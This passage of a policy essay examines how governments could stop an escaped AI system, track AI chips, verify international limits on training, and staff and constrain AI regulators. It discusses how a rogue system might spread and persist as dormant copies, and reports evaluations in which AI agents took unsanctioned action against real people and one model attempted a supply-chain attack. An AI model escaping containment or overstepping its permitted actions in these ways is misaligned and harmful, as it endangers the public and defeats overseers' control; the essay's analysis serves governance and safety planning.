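The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, and the developer can usually carry them out alone. Class 1 measures would shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network, and would need national or international coordination. Class 2 measures would cut off power or industrial production over wide areas, with catastrophic side effects.

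The best time to act is soon after an escape, when a capable system may still depend on a few identifiable machines. The government then has a second chance to meet the original condition, where *e* is now the time the system needs to establish itself in many places. Officials would have to send their orders to cloud companies and network operators, not to the developer. A shutdown law that covers only developers, as the Kill Switch Act mostly does, would give them no power over these companies.

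Authorities that contain a system by cutting off a network must also remove any dormant copies before reconnecting it, or the system could start running again. Gruetzemacher therefore includes a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containment and recovery. It may be the hardest part of the plan, because officials would face daily pressure to restore services and would have no certain way to confirm that every copy was gone.

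The plan is conceptual and does not explain how to detect an incident or verify that it is real. This is a serious gap for Class 2, which Gruetzemacher says requires extremely high confidence. Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly.

Gruetzemacher summarises two 2025 studies on preparedness by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government. Somani and colleagues proposed a framework for emergency preparedness and response that emphasises how ready organisations are and how well they coordinate. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. Much of this is ordinary emergency planning. A government has to decide who can declare an emergency, how to reach data centre operators at night, and how officials will communicate if they cannot trust their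 own networks. Settling these questions beforehand costs little and shortens *c*.

### Last resorts

Vermeer, also of RAND, examined much more drastic options for stopping an AI system that had spread around the world, including shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. Overall, Vermeer found that such measures would be very costly and might not work.

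The internet has no single owner or switch, and shutting it down completely would require cooperation from many operators in countries that may not trust one another. A shutdown would also interrupt payments, deliveries, medical services and much of the communication governments would need to manage the crisis. Gruetzemacher thinks partial disruption could still help, but that the system would probably keep spreading in some places. Using an AI program to catch a rogue system would also be dangerous, because the program might have to be as free of restrictions as its target, and people would then have two systems to control.

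Suppose a shutdown would do $5 trillion of damage and the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would do $100 trillion. If the shutdown had a 30% chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would be worthwhile on average only if the chance that the emergency was real exceeded about 17%. If the shutdown had only a 10% chance of working, the required chance of a real emergency would rise to 50%, and at 5% the shutdown would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain. These numbers are invented, and a risk of extinction is hard to express in dollars. But a measure that may not work requires much stronger evidence than one that will, and officials are likely to lack strong evidence in a fast emergency.

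A shutdown is easier to order if it will do less damage. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and backup power before any emergency, partly because leaders who expect manageable harm are more likely to authorise drastic action in time. If these preparations halved the damage in the example to $2.5 trillion, a shutdown with a 30% chance of working would be worthwhile if officials thought there was at least about an 8% chance that the emergency was real.

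## Can states control the chips and hold each other to limits?

Shutting down networks is a last resort partly because an escaped system could be running on almost any suitable machine. A government that already knew where most AI chips were could search a short list of buildings instead. It could also enforce a limit on training and show other governments that it was doing so.

Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. According to Barnett, a few factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for specialised memory and for the machines that print the smallest circuits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United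 States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Large stocks of chips are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Comparing the two figures would have given anyone reason to question where the servers were.

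But the number of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If officials lost track of a constant 1% of new chips, the computing power they lost track of each quarter would grow just as quickly.

### Finding the chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools a government might use by how ready the technology is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

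To **register existing chips**, a government would collect sales records from manufacturers, require owners to declare what they have, and inspect data centres. Shipment tracking and inspections both got a high grade. But a register that covered every large stock of chips is still only a proposal, and even the company that sold the chips can have difficulty counting them. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

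Fifty thousand chips is a small share of the world's total but would be enough for a dangerous project. Epoch AI treats the missing chips as equal to about 111,000 H100s, an Nvidia model that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If an H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, 111,000 of them in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks.

**Tracking new chips** is easier because they come from so few factories. The United States does this mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for some sales to China. Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers, and the Chinese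 buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Licences show only the sales of companies that follow the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations allege nearly 300,000 of these, though prosecutors have yet to prove many of the allegations. The rest of the estimate depends mostly on a guess that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered.

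Trade statistics support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that buyers the controls were supposed to exclude obtained Nvidia chips. Export controls have probably made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have been a poor way to find out where the chips are.

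**Location checks built into the chip** would help with this. In one design, a chip replies to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take less than 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they keep passing these checks, because a check is of little use if the owner can switch it off. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues graded this kind of tracking as low. It would also do little about chips already in use, because their owners could refuse to install the software.

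### Finding out what the chips are doing

If a limit on training leaves people free to use existing models, inspectors need to tell training from inference (running a model). Training a large model usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while copies of a finished model can serve customers on small, separate groups of chips. Inspectors can therefore get some clues from network traffic and power use. The difference is becoming less clear because much of the work in reinforcement learning, a type of training, is inference. The model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well.

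The simplest methods work today. A government can disconnect groups of chips from one another or switch them off, and Barnett and colleagues give data-centre control a high grade. Monitoring through the chip or software would let harmless work continue, but they give it a low grade.

**Sales limits that favour cloud access**, which Barnett recommends, would keep chips in a few large data centres and have small buyers rent them. The market has already moved far in this direction, with five companies owning most of the computing power. But renters can use chips located in another country. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

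The United States restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

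"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, which could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese developer might be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres.

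BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule may well slow Chinese developers. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

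The rule places no limit on what American companies may train, so it restrains a rival rather than the technology. It could also make chips harder to track. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If Chinese companies replace rented chips in Malaysia with smuggled ones at home, foreign governments will know less about what those companies are doing.

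### Why one country's restraint may fail

Suppose countries A and B can each limit frontier training or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B limits training | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits training** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by racing, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that restraint by one side can be unattractive because the careful country weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from the other country's systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months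 before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Verification makes cheating less attractive because a country that cheats may get caught. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Honesty is worth 3, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* is above one third. If sanctions take another point from a country that is caught, the threshold falls to one quarter.

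False alarms have the opposite effect. If an honest country had a 20% chance of facing a false accusation that ended the agreement, honesty would be worth only 2.6, and *d* would have to be above about 47%.

The table also assumes that winning the race would benefit the winner. Leaders who thought they would probably lose control of the winning system might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. Neither country would then want to cheat on a partner that kept its promise, but each might still race out of fear that the other would. With these numbers, A should limit training if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Verification would then be needed more to reassure each government that the other was keeping its promise than to deter cheating.

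### A proposed agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a treaty to limit AI training worldwide, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues offer a much more detailed version, which is the basis of the regime that Barnett describes. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

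The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are far lower than those in existing laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, the ban would start at about $1.4 million worth of computing and the approval requirement at about $14,000, so many university projects would need permission.

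Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. To enforce the restrictions on research, inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

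Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a research field with a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI aligned.

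Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry a great deal and end America's lead. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on a high estimate of the danger. They call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, but someone who put the chance at 0.1% could reasonably prefer a higher limit or none.

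### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues start from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A government has to show that it is using its declared chips as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
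| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | A country may not trust the chips' manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems |
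| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Barnett and colleagues find that most plans for a halt depend on tools with a low grade.

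A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of banned training runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, it would build a hidden one. In the payoff example, a 30% chance of being caught is too low to deter it unless exposure also brings sanctions. Combining several methods of detection improves the odds. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the hidden site, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. But a government that chose a small and loyal staff might defeat all three.

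These methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would not reliably reveal a small group running a stolen model, and they can't show whether the limit is low enough to prevent a disaster.

Barnett and colleagues describe another limit that would be easier to check, a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. Satellite images and electricity use would show whether a factory was operating, so rivals would not have to let each other inside. But existing chips would keep working, and some of the factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

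### What nuclear inspectors could count

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and Barnett takes this as evidence that rivals can do so again. New START, the last of these treaties, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers, and each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, choosing a missile and counting the warheads on it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

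Inspectors could count chips much as they count missiles. Chips can have serial numbers, and a hall full of them is about as easy to inspect as a missile base. But a missile has only one purpose, while the same chip can train a banned model one day and translate documents the next. If inspectors made 18 visits a year to 100 declared data centres, each centre would have an 18% chance of being visited that year, and the visit could fall on a day when its chips were doing permitted work.

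Nobody can count copies of a model's weights or the training methods that researchers carry in their heads. Inspections of civilian nuclear fuel are a closer comparison for chip controls than START is, because nuclear fuel, like chips, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Chips have one advantage over uranium because a chip could record its own use, if engineers can make the record hard to falsify.

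### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. The most definite result was the dialogue and incident channel that the United States announced in September. In the payoff example, such a channel would mainly reduce false alarms. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident before Beijing took it for an attack.

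The results of the November summit in Shenzhen are less clear. Thorbecke reported that China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

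Nothing reported from either summit limits training, requires chips to be counted or lets inspectors in. The talks fit the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence before they accept limits. Barnett suggests that the two governments could next tell each other where their major AI data centres are. But the American rule on remote access took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen summit, which probably made China less willing to reveal where its chips are.

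### Secret sites, scattered chips and states that refuse

Both countries may keep large numbers of chips in secret military sites and refuse to admit inspectors. Even a government with no secret project would have to open these sites to prove that it had none. Satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could show roughly how many chips a site holds without revealing what the chips are used for. This might be enough to rule out a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a few hundred would be easy to miss.

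A developer could also use **distributed training**, which spreads one training run over many small clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of sixteen H100s. Each can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so five or six could together exceed the 10²⁴ limit in that time. Slow connections would waste some of their capacity, but AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower maximum would bring more small users under supervision, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

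**States that refuse** to join are a smaller problem if they have few chips. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, but it could make its own plutonium, whereas no country outside the existing supply chain can make leading AI chips. Withholding chips could therefore work better than withholding uranium, as long as a few friendly countries control the factories. Barnett warns that the regime would become unworkable if states outside it had enough untracked chips.

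No coalition could easily force the United States or China to join an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assess, proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Deterrence requires less trust than a treaty, but sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A lasting agreement would probably require American and Chinese leaders to prefer a limit on both countries to winning the race.

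## Can governments be trusted with these powers, and are they able to use them?

Britain had laws to protect child workers before 1833, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That year it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. As Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) used this example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to argue that new laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them.

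A government with powers over chips, licences and shutdowns may lack the people and equipment to use those powers, or it may have both and misuse them. A bigger budget helps with the shortage but can make the misuse worse.

### What the powers demand

Suppose a regulator wants three resident inspectors at each of six developers, a testing team of 40, and two officials on duty at all hours to receive alarms. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so the regulator needs 18 + 40 + 10 = 68 staff. If each costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the total is about $20 million a year, excluding computing power. The regulator also needs secure machines for running dangerous models and the right to obtain those models.

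Acting quickly takes preparation. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and regulators closed it the next day. They had clear legal authority, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already taken over hundreds of failed American banks. Supervisors had been much slower to act on earlier signs of trouble, and 31 of their findings against the bank were still unresolved when it failed.

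### Britain's institute can measure but not compel

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-equipped public body of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

That money pays for work such as AISI's tests of two OpenAI models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had planted a way to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time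 on this network.

The institute's own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), adds that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real companies may therefore be harder to break into. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the test did measure a large change. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, or about $2,000 for 12 attempts. Running a test can therefore be cheap, although designing a good one takes expensive experts.

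The institute could do this only because OpenAI cooperated. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The institute published its results on 1 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it could not have delayed the release or ordered a repair.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the past month. British officials depended on Washington's decision for 17 days,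 until the administration dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). These powers would help with companies that do business in Britain, but they would be harder to enforce against a developer that kept its best model in California for internal use, especially if the US government told the developer not to comply.

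A public laboratory can also lose control of what it tests. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. In October it described security changes and the work that remained. If Parliament gave the institute more dangerous models, it would have to pay for safer places to run them.

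### The American centre has less of almost everything

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's. That would pay for half of the 68 people in the example.

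| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | About $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts | A small team with no permanent director |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |
| Publication of findings | Regular | Stopped in 2026 |

The government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April. Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that the next director had resigned after three months and that the head of CAISI's parent agency had taken over temporarily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same day.

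Congress could fix the centre's budget fairly cheaply. IFP, a think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. NIST, its parent agency, has proposed an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law.

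The US government as a whole can do more than the centre's budget suggests. The executive order of 2 June assigned the measurement of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. In a letter about the order, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The new tests are classified, and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. The government may therefore be considerably more able than it looks, but outsiders cannot check.

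### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, is more likely with AI because the companies employ most of the experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a British institute staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. The institute is good in large part because of their experience, and banning such hires would leave it with few people who understand the models. But some of them may hope to return to the industry. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason not to annoy them, so a legal right of access would make it more independent as well as more capable.

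The worst American example of regulatory capture in recent decades is probably the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 it approved BP's revised plan for closing off a well in the Gulf of Mexico on the same day it received the plan. Four days later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at the well, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill.

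The agency was neither able to regulate the industry properly nor trustworthy. It had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Since 1991 it had considered requiring companies to adopt safety management systems, but the industry objected, and the rule came only after the spill. In 2008 an inspector general found that employees in its revenue programme had accepted gifts from oil companies. More inspectors would have solved only part of the problem, because the agency was supposed to both restrain the industry and raise money from it.

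After the spill, the government gave leasing, safety and revenue to separate bodies. In the 1970s, Congress had similarly split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. The American AI centre still combines promotion and regulation, and its new name emphasises innovation. NIST's budget proposal justifies the extra money as a way to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance".

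Separating the roles helps, but it does not guarantee that a regulator will act. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay. The commission hesitated over a single plant even though it had money, engineers and inspectors on site. An official asked to switch off an AI system used by millions would face far more pressure.

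An agency's funding also affects how well it regulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could switch regulators by changing their charters. Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007 and nearly collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished the office. A levy on AI developers could pay for a strong regulator, but developers should not be able to choose which regulator collects it.

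American law usually protects an independent agency by giving its leaders fixed terms and limiting the president's power to dismiss them. This protection has weakened. In 2025 the president dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving any of the reasons listed in the statute. The AI centre lacks even that protection. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. This could politicise the centre's findings, as critics fear, and also bring it influence and money, as others think.

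### Rules that favour the largest companies

Safety rules can protect big companies from competition. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that large developers call for regulation partly because favorable rules would strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. A $20 million annual compliance cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

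Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this effect. The government could also pay for small developers' evaluations, which would keep the safety standard the same for everyone.

The choice of evaluators can also entrench a few organisations. At a Harvard panel, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face warned against letting only 20 organisations judge models (Simon, 2026, *Who's in charge here?*). Ghosh wants the public to be able to report problems. This would usefully add to official testing, though the public cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally.

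Officials can also favor some customers over others. In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. Giving defenders a model that is good at hacking before criminals can use it makes sense for security. But a company that gets the model months before its rivals also gains a commercial advantage, and the public cannot tell whether officials chose a particular company for security reasons or to give it that advantage.

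The usual remedy is to make officials publish their reasons. If they had to state their criteria and explain each refusal, a rejected company could compare its treatment with that of others. Some details would have to stay secret, so an inspector general with security clearance could check the full file and publish a shorter account. Similarly, when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a great deal, an inspector general has to report on what went wrong and how the regulator had supervised the bank. The report comes too late to help that bank, but officials know in advance that their supervision will be reviewed after such a failure.

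### Watching who computes what

Governments that track chips would be able to see private activity that they can't see now. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that global controls on AI are unwise and unlikely to work, and that mass surveillance to enforce them could limit people's liberties. Thierer also opposes a general requirement for prior approval, because it would deprive society of new products and the chance to learn by trial and error.

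How serious the surveillance would be depends on what officials collect. A register showing 100,000 chips in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but records of what each customer runs could reveal a company's trade secrets or a journalist's research. A law could limit routine monitoring to the location, number and power use of chips in large clusters, and require a warrant for anything more.

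That limit would be hard to keep if a dangerous model spread, because officials would then want to look inside small clusters too. Someone who cares about privacy therefore has a reason to prefer early limits on training, which affect a few companies, to a later search that could affect almost everyone. Thierer would probably answer that the early limits would not work and that governments would end up imposing both the limits and the search.

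Expiry dates are supposed to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. The Patriot Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, an appeals court ruled the bulk collection unlawful in 2015, and the provision lapsed in 2020. An expiry date on a whole law provides modest protection, because legislators tend to renew the law. An expiry date on each order is stronger if officials have to persuade a judge every time they want an extension.

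### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear that a government will use a safety power against a company it dislikes now has a real example. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work.

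The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander who depends on a model has good reason to worry that the supplier might change or withdraw it during an operation. Elected governments also usually decide how their armed forces fight, and many people would not want a company to make that decision. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its views.

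In August a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

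Both courts could be partly right. A supplier's control over its model can be a real risk even when officials invoke it because they are angry with the supplier. Political misuse of a vague security power is therefore hard to prove, because officials can nearly always offer a plausible justification. A shutdown power would be harder to abuse if officials had to show a judge evidence of a specific event, such as a model disabling its monitoring.

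The judge would also have to act quickly. More than six months after the designation, the courts still disagreed. If a shutdown order lasted that long, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $10 billion before it knew whether the order was legal. The threat alone might make it give in on an unrelated dispute. If the order expired after three days unless a judge extended it, the company would lose about $165 million in that time, which is still a lot of money but would give the government much less leverage.

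Court review can come after a regulator acts, as it does in banking. Regulators can seize a failing national bank without asking a judge first, and the bank then has 30 days to challenge the seizure in federal court. Even if the bank wins, it may not survive, because its customers will have gone elsewhere. Later review protects an AI developer better than it protects a bank, because the developer can switch its model back on.

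The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The court accepted that a developer's influence over its model can be a security risk, so a military customer might object to the developer keeping that ability. Congress would have to decide who should be able to shut down a model that the armed forces use.

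### Who regulates the state's own AI?

In the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted limits on dangerous uses and the government refused them. A state that wants better weapons or surveillance may be less cautious than the companies, yet much of the case for public governance depends on the state being more cautious. The state may also be reluctant to slow a developer whose models its armed forces need.

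The obvious safeguard is to regulate the state's own AI systems, but few rules do so. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry trained a model in secret, the Act's duties to test it and report incidents would not apply, although the model could escape as easily as a commercial one. Even Thierer, who opposes most precautionary rules, accepts that some may be necessary for pervasive automated policing, which mainly governments carry out.

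Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. For decades, the US government ran its weapons factories with almost no outside safety oversight, and some became severely contaminated. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can enter the sites, see classified information and make recommendations. The energy secretary must accept or reject each recommendation publicly, unless the matter is classified.

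A similar board could inspect military and intelligence AI projects without revealing what the systems do. It could check whether the machines are isolated, anybody reads the alarms, and the operators have practised a shutdown. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, because Congress left the final decision to the department that runs the factories. An AI board with the same powers could tell Congress that a military system was unsafe, but it could not switch the system off.
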